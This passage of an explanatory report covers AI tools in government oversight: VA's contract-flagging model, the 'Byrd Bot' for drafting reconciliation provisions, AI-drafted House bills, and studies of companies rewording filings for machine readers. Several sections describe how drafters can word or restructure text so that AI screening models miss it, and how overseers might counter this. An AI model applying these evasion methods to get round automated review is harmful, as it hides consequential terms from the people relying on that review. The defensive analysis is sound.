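ProPublica compared the flagged contracts with public contracting records and found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments. Others were for analyzing blood samples for a VA research project and for tools to measure and improve nursing care. No other cancellations have been publicly linked to the tool, and the evidence for these is only that the contracts were both flagged and cancelled. VA might have cancelled some of them anyway.

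In a June 13, 2025 letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, asked VA's Inspector General to determine the recipient and purpose of every terminated contract that Lavingia had identified, and what instructions he had received.

The Inspector General's review, published in September 2026, examined 2,210 contract actions, which can be whole contracts or single orders under them. VA had ended 435 of them "for convenience", meaning the government chose to stop although the contractor had not failed. Those 435 were worth about $1.1 billion, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). There appears to be no published count of how many of the 435 the tool had flagged.

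The review showed how unreliable VA's own lists were. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a scathing account of the report, reports that only 366 of the 1,667 entries on the July list were real terminations. Most of the rest were supply orders that had ended normally, for items such as prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. One official told the Inspector General that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine had already reported in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* that VA took credit for cancelling contracts it had not cancelled.

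*VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA first valued the terminated contracts at $120.9 billion. A tracking dashboard had miscalculated the values, listing one $74 million action at more than $21 billion. Nothing links the dashboard's errors to Lavingia's tool, but the same quick check would have caught the errors in both. In January 2026, Sen. Angus King pointed out that the listed total was more than all of VA's contracts were worth, according to his office. VA sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026, but the Inspector General did not audit the list and made no recommendations.

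### Whether people really reviewed the list

Lavingia says in his defense that nobody could have reviewed 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and that he only supplied a list. He put the munchable contracts at the top and the others below, and he says that no contract was ended without human review. He told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that career experts responsible for the contracts, contracting officials and senior leaders took part in the decisions. He called the review a "commonsense precedent".

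Ninety thousand contracts are too many for one engineer to read, but VA had nearly 500,000 employees, some of whom already managed these contracts. At ten minutes per contract, a first look would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 90 people working full time for a month. At an hour each, it would have taken about 540 people. Diverting that many staff would have been disruptive, and ten minutes is too short for a careful reading, but the model's review wasn't careful either. Lavingia said that the deadline was not really possible to meet even with code.

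Reviewing only the contracts the tool flagged was much more manageable. A dozen people could review 2,000 contracts in a month, at an hour per contract. If VA gave its experts that much time, their review could have caught errors like the ceiling lifts.

The best evidence on how much time officials had comes from before the tool. On February 21, 2025, they received 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, clear them with deputy under secretaries and report back. Ten people splitting the list and working without a break would have had about six minutes for each action. Some offices didn't finish. The director of one procurement office told the Inspector General that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead regardless. One employee told ProPublica they had just a few hours to justify a contract. An internal email, also from before the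 tool, limited each justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words.

So in February an expert's silence could count as agreement. If VA treated Lavingia's list the same way, a contract like the one for ceiling lifts would have faced cancellation by default both when the model found no information and when the staff ran out of time.

How much time staff had for Lavingia's list is not publicly known. VA's advisers issued at least 47 orders to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts between February and June 2025, so the pressure lasted through his time there, which ended on May 9, according to The Public's Radio. The lists came from several offices at once, in inconsistent formats, and sometimes listed the same action twice. VA had no database to track them until April. It also cut its contracting staff by about 15% between April and November, according to Congress's audit agency,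 GAO (2026).

Some evidence supports VA. Even if all 435 terminations in the Inspector General's count had been on the tool's list, which is very unlikely given the February start, they would make up less than 22% of its flags. VA therefore seems not to have terminated most flagged contracts, although it may have let some expire. Human review probably prevented many terminations, but this doesn't show that it prevented the right ones. Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the terminations generally complied with the rules. Those rules govern how an agency ends a contract, so a contracting officer can follow them and still end a service that a hospital needs.

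The justifications that ProPublica published give the model's conclusion without quoting the contract, so reviewers did not get the highlighted passages that helped readers in the trials of legal AI tools. A VA expert who already knew a contract could reject a bad justification at once, but a senior official who didn't know the contract would have had to open it to check.

The February round shows that people can also do this badly without a language model. VA announced those cuts, paused them within days, and then reversed some.

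### Faults that a better model would and would not fix

Some of the tool's faults would be less likely today than in early 2025. Almost any contract would now fit whole in a leading model's context window. Current models are also much better at extracting details, and would probably have flagged that a contract with every field blank could not be assessed.

A better model would still have extracted the wrong value from an outdated version of a contract. Looking up the value in a public database would have avoided this error and doesn't require a language model.

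The undefined criteria are a harder problem. A stronger model might well infer that hospitals need the internet and spare those contracts. But the model would be deciding what VA's policy was, and another model, or the same model with a slightly different prompt, might decide differently. Whether VA staff could take over a job depends on who works there and whether VA may hire more people, and no contract states either. More than 500 contracts were on the list because the model classed their work as easy to bring in-house. Lavingia later acknowledged that some of these jobs might be better left to contractors, and that VA couldn't hire people to do them because of a hiring freeze.

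VA already had a better method, a questionnaire for staff who knew the answers. Its questions were nearly the same as Lavingia's, covering whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, required skills that VA couldn't hire, or was only administrative support such as scheduling. According to Bureaucracy Times, the deadlines were too short to use it properly. San Francisco also let its own departments judge STARA's findings, whereas Lavingia left that judgment to the model.

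Nobody seems to have measured how often the tool was wrong. The staff responsible could have judged 50 flagged and 50 unflagged contracts drawn at random, which would have taken about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The decisions VA had already made in February and March could not have been used to check the tool, because staff had made many of them in a hurry.

Without such a sample, corrections came only from complaints. Lavingia thought one part of the instructions probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that all the clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with the model flagging too few contracts. If a team fixes only missed contracts, false flags can increase without anyone noticing.

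VA has had similar trouble with other AI tools. In 2026 its Inspector General found that VA had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited its ability to monitor errors, FedScoop reported. VA officials declined to tell ProPublica whether they would keep using the munchable tool.

Lavingia had published a version of the code on the code-sharing site GitHub in late March 2025, hoping that other agencies would use it and that the public would see how VA was thinking about cuts. VA contractors then messaged him to ask why they had lost contracts or how to keep them. Anyone who read the code could see that the model assessed a contract by its first 10,000 characters and that the words "direct patient care" carried the most weight. A contractor could have moved those words to the first page of the next contract without changing the service, although there is no evidence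 that anyone did.

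## The Byrd rule and the AI tool built to draft provisions that satisfy it

Congressional drafters openly reword provisions to satisfy the Senate's Byrd rule, a screen applied by people. In January 2026, a group of House Republicans announced an AI tool to help them do this.

### How the Senate screens a reconciliation bill

Budget reconciliation is a fast procedure for changing tax and spending laws. Congress first passes a budget resolution that sets targets for committees, which then write the bill. Senators may debate it for no more than 20 hours, so opponents can't block it by prolonging debate, and it needs only a simple majority to pass. These advantages led legislators to add unrelated provisions. In October 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 of them in a single bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). The Byrd rule followed in 1986.

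Under the rule, a provision is "extraneous" if at least one of these statements is true of it:

- It changes neither federal spending nor revenue, nor the terms and conditions under which the government spends or collects money.
- It costs money, and its committee has missed its budget target.
- It falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee responsible for that part of the bill.
- Its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects.
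- It adds to the deficit after the years the bill covers, and nothing in the same part of the bill offsets the cost.
- It deals with Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs.

A provision can affect the budget and still violate the Byrd rule. In 2021 Democrats tried to raise the federal minimum wage through reconciliation. The raise would have changed federal wages, tax receipts and perhaps Medicaid costs, but the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that these effects were merely incidental to a broad change in labor policy.

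The phrase "terms and conditions" allows some text that has no cost of its own, such as rules on who qualifies for a benefit. The Congressional Research Service describes a test under which such text is probably a necessary condition if removing it would change the estimated cost of the provision around it, and arguably extraneous if not.

To enforce the Byrd rule, a senator has to object to specific text. If the presiding officer agrees, that text is removed and the rest of the bill stays intact. Overturning the decision takes 60 votes. Most enforcement happens earlier, in a review that staff call the "Byrd bath". The parliamentarian hears both parties' arguments about each disputed provision, and the majority usually removes whatever she advises against.

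People searching a bill for Byrd rule violations have a strong reason to look, because each violation they find can remove a provision that they could not have outvoted. House Democrats, who found the AI clause in the 2025 budget bill, had no such power. But like Rule XVI, the Byrd rule does not test whether a provision matters. A deep cut to a health program can pass, even though tables of contents and short titles fail. A violation also stays in the bill if nobody notices it. The invented drilling amendment would probably be extraneous, since any effect on the federal budget is incidental to which company pays for a spill, but some senator's staff would first have to work out what the amendment did.

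The majority can also get around the screen. The parliamentarian only gives advice, which senators may ignore, and majority leaders of both parties have replaced parliamentarians. Some of the tests also depend on the baseline used to measure a change in the deficit, which the rule does not specify, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. In 2025 the Republican budget chairman chose a baseline that assumed existing tax policy would continue, which makes extending an expiring tax cut look free. Republicans then voted down a Democratic attempt to get the parliamentarian's opinion on that choice.

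### The AI clause, rewritten for the Senate

The House bill paired a ban on state AI laws with $500 million for the Department of Commerce to update its AI and computer systems. On May 30, 2025, eight days after the House vote, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that the ban could not survive the Senate (Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*). He wrote that its effects on the federal budget were remote and much weaker than those of the minimum wage increase that had failed in 2021. He also argued that the ban was not a necessary condition of the $500 million, because the department would have bought the same systems without it.

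Weil listed three options for Republicans who wanted to keep the ban in the bill. They could hope that no senator objected, pressure or replace the parliamentarian, or override her. He thought all three unlikely to work. The Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition of federal money, an option Weil had not listed.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| What the text does | Bars states and localities from enforcing most AI laws | Requires states to observe the same ban if they want federal broadband money |
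| Money attached | $500 million for the Department of Commerce's own systems | An extra $500 million for a $42.45 billion broadband program |
| What happens to a state that wants to enforce its AI law | It can't enforce the law | It can enforce the law but gives up the money |
| Byrd rule | Weil and others expected it to fail | MacDonough found that it passed |

Inside Global Tech called MacDonough's finding a surprise and said the link to federal spending had helped bring it about. The Congressional Research Service's check helps reconstruct her reasoning. A condition that decides which states get broadband money works like an eligibility rule, and removing it could change who gets paid.

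The two versions have the same effect on a state that takes the money, but the Senate version has no effect on the AI laws of a state that refuses it. The clause's force therefore depended on how much money a state would lose by refusing, and the text left some doubt about that. Spread evenly over 50 states, the new $500 million comes to $10 million each, which a large state could easily give up. The whole program comes to about $850 million each, which few states could give up.

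MacDonough reportedly asked Cruz in late June to rewrite the clause so that it clearly left the existing program alone. A news report from the time, *Ted Cruz can’t get all Republicans to back his fight against state AI laws*, described a change that seemed to protect states' access to the $42 billion. If it did, the review reduced the typical penalty by a factor of 85 but left the clause in the bill. The Senate removed the clause days later by an ordinary vote.

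Rewriting the clause to satisfy the Byrd rule also made it harder to find with a search. A standing search for provisions that override state law would have found the House version. The Senate version overrides no state law. A model given the same description might still have flagged it, but only by working out how the funding condition would affect a state that needed the money.

### The Byrd Bot

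The Republican Study Committee, a caucus of nearly 190 conservative House members, has no formal role in writing legislation. On January 13, 2026, it published a plan for another reconciliation bill, *Making the American Dream Affordable Again* (2026), and announced an AI tool of its own, "trained on thousands of Byrd Rule documents". The caucus said the tool would draft provisions that satisfy the rule and head off objections from Democrats. Jodey Arrington, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Budget Committee, called the tool the Byrd Bot.

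The committee has published little else about the tool. "Trained" could mean that developers adjusted a model on these documents, or only that a standard model draws on them through RAG. The plan doesn't name the model or the documents. No accuracy figures appear to be public. The developers could run a simple test by holding back the provisions that MacDonough reviewed in 2025 and checking how often the tool predicts her advice.

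Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes the plan as $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. In the plan itself, the $1.6 trillion is spending cuts alone, and tax cuts and other costs lower the net deficit reduction to just over $1 trillion. The plan has 54 proposals, most a sentence or two long, and House Republicans had already introduced or passed nearly 70% of them. It contains no legislative text, so outsiders can't see what Byrd Bot wrote or which proposals it helped with. The Republican Study Committee called the list "Byrd-rule-tested", which presumably refers to its own testing, since the parliamentarian reviews actual bills.

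Many of the proposals nevertheless pursue a policy through a tax, a fee or a condition on federal money, as the Senate's AI clause did. The plan also calls for writing President Trump's executive orders into law, changing their language where necessary to fit the Byrd rule.

| Policy | Form in the plan | Budget effect claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping transgender women out of women's college sports | Excise tax on colleges that let them compete | $275 million more revenue |
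| Opposing rent control and local limits on immigration enforcement | No federal housing money for places that have either | $48 billion less spending |
| Denying driver's licenses to undocumented immigrants | Less transportation money for states and cities that issue them or limit immigration enforcement | $76.3 billion less spending |
| Discouraging lawsuits under environmental laws | Fees on the lawsuits | $4.4 billion more revenue |
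| Discouraging states from setting stricter emissions standards | Fee for the waiver application they need | None given |

The claimed savings depend on the policy partly failing. If every city gave up rent control to keep its housing money, the government would save nothing. A larger saving helps show that a provision is budgetary, but it also implies that more cities will accept the penalty and keep rent control.

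Estimates like these are the usual evidence that a provision affects the budget. They normally come from Congress itself, through the Congressional Budget Office or the Joint Committee on Taxation. The plan instead takes many of its figures from the Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill, a Republican-aligned think tank, and urges the Senate Budget Committee to consider using estimates from the White House budget office. Democrats preparing a challenge would therefore have to check the estimate as well as the wording.

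### What happened to the plan

House leaders were cautious from the start. Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters in January that there was "no consensus yet", and Republicans had only a one-seat majority. The second reconciliation bill ended up much narrower, funding immigration enforcement for several years, and passed the House on June 9, 2026. No report links the Byrd Bot to its text.

MacDonough's advice still caused trouble for Republicans. She found that $1 billion for the Secret Service, connected to a proposed White House ballroom, broke the Byrd rule (Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026)). The spending plainly affects the budget, so the provision presumably failed one of the rule's other tests. A tool that checked only for budget effects would have approved it. Trump responded by demanding that the Senate majority leader, John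 Thune, fire her. Thune defended her and said that her rulings "break both ways".

The Republican Study Committee kept working on a further bill. In June it met the heads of the Congressional Budget Office and the Joint Committee on Taxation's staff, along with allied think tanks, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Group Convenes Budget Experts on Third Reconciliation Bill* (2026). In November the Republicans lost both chambers. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* that two weeks later they still had no clear plan for a last bill to deliver the $350 billion in extra defense money that Trump wanted. Santaliz (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*. There is no public sign that the parliamentarian has ever reviewed a provision that the Byrd Bot wrote.

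### Help with compliance, or a way around the rule

Arrington argues that the tool can identify likely objections early, so that drafters can write provisions with a better chance of being found eligible. In 2025 Republicans spent months on provisions that MacDonough then found ineligible. August Pfluger, the caucus's chairman, told Deseret News that the tool would be mostly preventative, because it would show what the parliamentarian had decided before and apply the same standard to the caucus's bill. He also complained of "known bias" in the parliamentarian's office. A searchable record of past advice could help either party show that MacDonough had treated similar provisions differently, and Arrington said it might help Republicans argue their case to her.

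Much of this is unobjectionable. Drafters are supposed to write provisions that obey the rules, and lawyers have always advised on how to do so. If the tool predicts that a provision will fail under the Byrd rule and its sponsor drops it, the rule has kept it out of the bill sooner and with less work.

It is a problem if the sponsor keeps the policy and changes only the wording. Byrd wanted to protect the budget process and to keep major non-budget policy under the Senate's normal rules, with full debate. A ban on state AI laws is the same kind of policy decision whether it is written as a prohibition or as a condition on broadband money, but only the condition got past the parliamentarian. Human drafters found that wording in a few weeks. A tool could make the same conversion easy enough to try on every provision, including minor ones that would never have justified an expert's time.

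Such a tool could help without being very accurate. Suppose drafters can think of 100 wordings for a policy, the parliamentarian would accept 5 of them, and the tool approves 4 of those 5 and 10% of the other 95. The tool then approves 13 or 14 wordings, and a drafter who picks one of them at random succeeds about 30% of the time instead of 5%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the parliamentarian considers what a provision does, and many wordings do the same thing. Arrington conceded that the "human element" can't be modeled completely. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that decisions often depend on judgments about the particular proposal.

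Critics of the rule would say that the screen gives too much power to one unelected official. Brendan Boyle, the Pennsylvania Democrat who had attacked the AI clause on the House floor, told Deseret News that lawmakers should "rein in the power of the Senate parliamentarian". But if the parliamentarian lost that power and nothing replaced it, the majority could put the House version of the AI clause into a reconciliation bill without needing a Byrd Bot.

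### Could opponents use the same tool?

The caucus has not released the Byrd Bot, but Democrats could build their own. Rulings on the Senate floor appear in the Congressional Record, and the Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 Senate Budget Committee volume for several of the parliamentarian's advisory opinions. A model could compare every provision in a bill with the six tests and with past decisions, much as STARA applied one question to every passage in a code. It would list the provisions most open to challenge, and staff would take the strongest challenges to the parliamentarian.

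A challenger's version of the tool would have an easier job in one respect, because a provision must pass all six tests and a challenger needs to find only one failure. Challengers could also tolerate false alarms, which would waste staff time but not lose the case. However, the tool would correctly find no violation in a provision that complies, such as a ban that drafters have turned into a valid condition.

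Opponents would then need to search instead for policy that takes the form of a budget measure. They could ask for every section that makes federal money depend on a state's laws, or every new tax or fee that falls only on people who do something the sponsors dislike. Both descriptions are specific enough for a targeted search, and together they would catch every row of the table above. Finding a provision this way would not get it removed under the Byrd rule, but members would know what they were voting on, which was enough to defeat the AI clause.

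Drafters and challengers would not have equal time or tools. Drafters can work for months, while challengers have to wait for the text. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but none of the more advanced tools. A chatbot can compare a pasted section with the six tests, but checking a thousand-page bill that way would be slow. Democrats also showed little interest in January. Those on the Senate Budget Committee posted that there was "no need to use" such a system, and Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, found it strange that anyone would need AI to comply with Senate rules.

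### AI-drafted bills at the House Office of the Legislative Counsel

The Byrd rule applies only to reconciliation bills. Most House bills go through a different check, the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text or correct draft text that members bring. Congressional staff and outside groups increasingly use chatbots to write that draft text.

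The office was busy before this began. Warren Burke, who heads it, gave Congress the figures up to April 2025 in his *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025). *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports the full-year 2025 figures from his March 2026 testimony.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced in the House | 6,536 (2015–16) | 10,564 (2023–24) |
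| Amendments the office prepared | 14,682 (2015–16) | 21,484 (2023–24) |
| Attorneys | 47 (2018) | 78 (2025) |
| Average experience of an attorney | 15.5 years (2018) | 12.1 years (April 2025) |
| Attorneys with under ten years' service | 40% (2018) | 58% (2025) |

The number of attorneys has roughly kept pace with the number of bills, but their experience has not. Introduced bills are only part of the office's work. In 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each one that members introduced. Including amendments, that is about 760 documents for each of its 68 attorneys, or three every two working days. Amendments also make bills longer late in the process. The 2025 defense bill was 1,008 pages when it left committee. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the bill the House passed was 1,484 pages.

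In the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, the office received 5,623 requests, up 72% from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Burke did not attribute the increase to chatbots, and the number of bills had been climbing for a decade.

The evidence on AI comes from Politico, which interviewed eight people who work or have worked with the office and published its report on August 17, 2026. One of them, who had advised the office on the technology, said that the office's lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than they would need to write it themselves. This is one person's estimate, though many headlines repeated it as a finding about the whole office. Neither the office nor Politico appears to have counted the AI-drafted requests or measured how long the fixes took. Four House staff members said that AI drafting was becoming routine, and a Republican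 aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills.

The reported errors are mostly small. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) mentions wrong terms, incorrect citations and missed details. NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals* adds misquoted statutes and faulty definitions, which could lead to lawsuits. The House's Comparative Print Suite can flag a misquoted statute, but not an amendment that quotes the statute correctly and has the wrong effect.

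Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico a harder example, the choice between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. Suppose a member wants to give people $1,000 toward home repairs. A $1,000 credit cuts the tax bill by $1,000. A $1,000 deduction cuts taxable income by that amount, which saves $220 for someone taxed at 22%. An ordinary credit or a deduction gives nothing to someone who owes no tax, but a grant could pay that person the full $1,000. A chatbot asked for "tax relief for home repairs" has to choose one of these, and each produces a plausible bill. If nobody notices the choice, the bill contains a consequential provision that no one decided on or hid, so a search for hidden favors would not explain it.

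Ballou's former colleagues are the people most likely to notice, but they no longer review every text. By April 2025 the office had set up its first "formatting only" track, which puts a client's own text into the proper form with no legal review, leaving attorneys more time for clients who want their advice. An overseer therefore can't infer from a bill's professional layout that a lawyer has read it, since a chatbot or a lobbyist may have written the text.

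TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) traces the problem to long before chatbots. For much of the postwar period, tax bills went through Ward Hussey, the House's chief tax drafter, who questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he wrote anything. From the mid-1990s, the House's tax-writing committee required legal text before its members debated a bill, and more people began to supply it. A chatbot that turns an idea straight into a bill skips Hussey's questions. The blog suggests that staff could instead use the same models in a back-and-forth that restores some of those questions. For example, a chatbot could prompt an aide to specify whether the member wants a credit or a grant before it drafts the bill.

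## Company filings rewritten for machine readers

Few reconciliation bills reach the Senate, so it would be hard to measure whether a tool like the Byrd Bot changes what drafters write. Company filings give researchers far more data. US companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every year, investors have long used software to read the reports, and until 2017 public logs recorded the internet address behind each download. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020; final version in the *Review of Financial Studies*, 2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used these logs to test whether companies write differently when they expect software to read their reports.

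Some executives openly adapt their wording. Luke Ellis, when he was chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that investors' algorithms might pick up.

### How to count machine readers

The researchers counted a download as a machine download if it came from a web crawler or from an internet address that downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. For each new filing, they estimated how many machine readers the company could expect by averaging the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters.

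When a filing's expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade in the direction the price then moved came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after the filing. However, a download doesn't prove that software analyzed the text.

Two other measures don't depend on the logs. One is the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs in the past five years. The other is the share of working-age people who have information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors are headquartered. Most investors chose those locations before they used AI, so this measure is unlikely to reflect other traits of the company.

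Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, for instance by formatting tables so that a program could extract the numbers. Downloads by people were not associated with easier-to-process filings. This adaptation is harmless and would help any overseer who uses a model.

### The words that companies stopped using

Researchers used to measure a filing's tone by counting words from a general list of negative words compiled at Harvard. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) showed that almost three-fourths of the words this list identified as negative in annual reports, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. Loughran and McDonald published their own list, which became a standard tool for investors' software and is publicly available in the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary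 w/ Sentiment Word Lists*.

The publication gave Cao and colleagues a before-and-after test. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, but not the words on the Harvard list. The test estimates

*N* = *β*₁(*M* × *P*) + *β*₂*M* + *δH* + controls

where *N* is the percentage of negative words in a filing, *M* is expected machine downloads and *H* is other downloads, both on a logarithmic scale. *P* is 0 for filings up to 2010 and 1 for filings from 2012, and the test leaves out 2011. The controls include the year and the company or its industry. A negative *β*₁ means that the link between machine readers and fewer negative words became stronger after the list came out.

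| Outcome | Change when machine downloads are one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Ease of processing by software | 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| Words on the finance list, after 2011 | A further 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points lower |
| Words on the Harvard list, after 2011 | No fall, and a rise in one version of the test |
| Words associated with lawsuits, after 2011 | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
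| Positive tone of managers' voices on earnings calls | 0.28 standard deviations higher |

The fall in negative words is about 5% of the average. A 10,000-word filing would contain roughly 200 words from the finance list, and a company with more machine readers would use about ten fewer.

The change is small, but the words that became rarer are informative ones, such as "restatement", "misstatement", "omitted", "alleged" and "inquiry". The ten words that declined most became 10 to 35% less frequent. An auditor might well search for "restatement", which means a company's correction of its earlier accounts. If a company describes the correction in other words, she won't find it.

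Companies about to raise a lot of outside money avoided listed words more than others did. Companies in the industries most exposed to lawsuits avoided them less, presumably because a court could later judge the wording misleading.

### Could something else explain the change?

Nearly all companies were using fewer negative words by then, so the result depends on the gap between companies with many machine readers and companies with few. The top and bottom thirds moved together until 2011 and then diverged.

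The economy was also recovering from the financial crisis, so companies may have used fewer negative words because they had less bad news to report. Machine downloads are highest for large, heavily traded companies, which may have recovered sooner than others. The result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced CEO departures.

They also emphasize that the use of words on the Harvard list didn't decline, but this is a weaker check than it seems. Most words on that list have little to do with bad financial news, so a real improvement in companies' finances would lower the count on the finance list and barely affect the Harvard one, just as avoiding the finance list's words would.

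The timing is also imprecise, because Loughran and McDonald posted their paper online in 2009 and some companies could have adapted early. However, other researchers cited it only ten times before 2011.

Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern after Google researchers released BERT, a language model that takes word order into account, in 2018. Companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced the share of sentences that BERT classed as negative in the section where managers discuss results. The test covers only one year after BERT's release, because it excludes 2018 and the data end in 2019. Still, two tests with different software gave similar results, so some companies probably did adapt.

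Cao and colleagues report that the word list also became worse at predicting stock returns after 2011, though trading signals often weaken once investors learn of them. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that the list's negative words became less negative over time in annual reports.

### Filings in the era of language models

In PwC's *When AI becomes the reader* (2026), 62% of surveyed investors said they use AI to analyze filings and earnings call transcripts. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or downplay what executives don't want to highlight.

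Advisers already sell help with writing for AI readers, mostly for legitimate purposes. Jones and Palmer, a British reporting consultancy, runs clients' draft reports through current language models before publication. It recommends clearer structure and consistent definitions, but also "deliberate handling of silence on sensitive topics", which could mean explaining a gap or concealing one. Romanek, in *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, advises companies to monitor how AI-driven investor platforms flag, quote and rate their disclosures.

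Companies can also respond by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examines forecasts that managers chose to issue from 2021 to 2023 about their own companies. It compares companies whose financial analysts had technical skills or degrees with companies whose analysts did not. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the first group's forecast rate fell relative to the second's by 19.8% of the average rate.

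The paper's explanation is that a model may invent a forecast for a company that issued none. Silence then hurts the company less, and investors trust genuine forecasts less. In the paper's 10,000 queries about companies' forecasts, ChatGPT 3.5 often made this kind of error. Newer models probably do so less often.

The comparison is also a loose measure of AI use. The paper cites a survey in which 46% of workers with science and technology degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with business, economics or communication degrees.

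Companies may also disclose more when their filings are easier to process. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this happened after a rule made filings easier to use. The paper itself examines a problem that drafters could exploit. A model may immediately find a footnote when asked about it, yet give it no weight when asked for an overall judgment. Reading comprehension tests would miss this because they ask about the footnote directly.

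Recent changes in wording may also come from companies using AI to write, rather than from companies tailoring their text to machine readers. According to *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, text that resembles AI writing became more common in managers' prepared remarks after early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. Such text is more positive and expresses less uncertainty, which is also what a company trying to please an algorithm would want. *More Than Human* studied earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found no sign that AI-generated language helped managers mislead investors, and managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it.

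### How far this applies to contracts and bills

No study appears to have measured whether drafters of contracts or bills adapt to AI readers. This would be difficult because there is no public record of who runs a bill through a model, and most contracts are private.

The closest parallel to the finance word list is a published set of search terms, such as LegBranch's twelve terms for spotting riders. Anyone drafting a rider can tell for certain whether it contains any of them. Some terms are easy to avoid, and others, such as "is amended", are harder. There is no evidence that drafters have tried to avoid them.

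A language model's judgment is less predictable because it depends on the model, the instructions and the surrounding text, and the drafter usually knows none of these. But drafters can test their text on the leading models, as Jones and Palmer do with annual reports. Suppose a model flags nine out of ten wordings of an unwelcome clause. A drafter who tries 20 wordings has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that the model doesn't flag, if the results are independent. An overseer's tool with 90% recall on ordinary contracts may therefore still miss this clause.

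Assuming that each rewording has an independent chance of escaping detection overstates the drafter's chances, because a model that understands what the clause does would flag most versions of it. But the drafter may not need the overseer's exact instructions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes gave the same wrong answer about a contract however they presented the question. An error that consistent would probably appear in both the drafter's tests and the overseer's review.

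Legal drafters have less freedom with words than companies do. A company can replace "restructuring" with "realignment" and report the same facts. If a drafter replaces "shall indemnify" with a softer phrase, a court may decide that nobody has to pay. A drafter who wants to keep the legal effect has to change the structure instead, as J.Crew's agreement did by spreading a single route across several clauses, or as the Senate did when it turned the ban on state AI laws into a funding condition. This takes more skill than replacing a word, but language models make both easier.

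The deterrents also differ. The threat of lawsuits seems to have restrained some companies, but a legislator doesn't risk being sued for wording a rider obscurely. A party to a contract may have to defend its wording in court, though perhaps only years later.

Existing accuracy figures don't show how well models find provisions worded to evade them, because the defects planted in benchmarks such as CLAUSE weren't chosen to get past the models under test. Researchers could measure the difference by giving drafters access to a screening model, asking them to rewrite harmful clauses without changing their effect, and reporting recall before and after. Overseers can make evasion harder by keeping their instructions private, using more than one model, and searching for effects they particularly care about, which an outsider would struggle to guess. Having people read some unflagged sections would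 still be worthwhile, because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Arbel and Becher on fine print

*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) considers what happens when ordinary consumers can use AI to read contracts. The law generally holds people to the contracts they accept, even if they haven't read them. Almost nobody reads standard terms, and according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, this may encourage companies to offer one-sided terms.

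Arbel and Becher argue that language models could do four things for these consumers:

- put complex terms in plain language
- adapt the explanation to the particular reader
- explain what a term means
- rank the contract against others on quality

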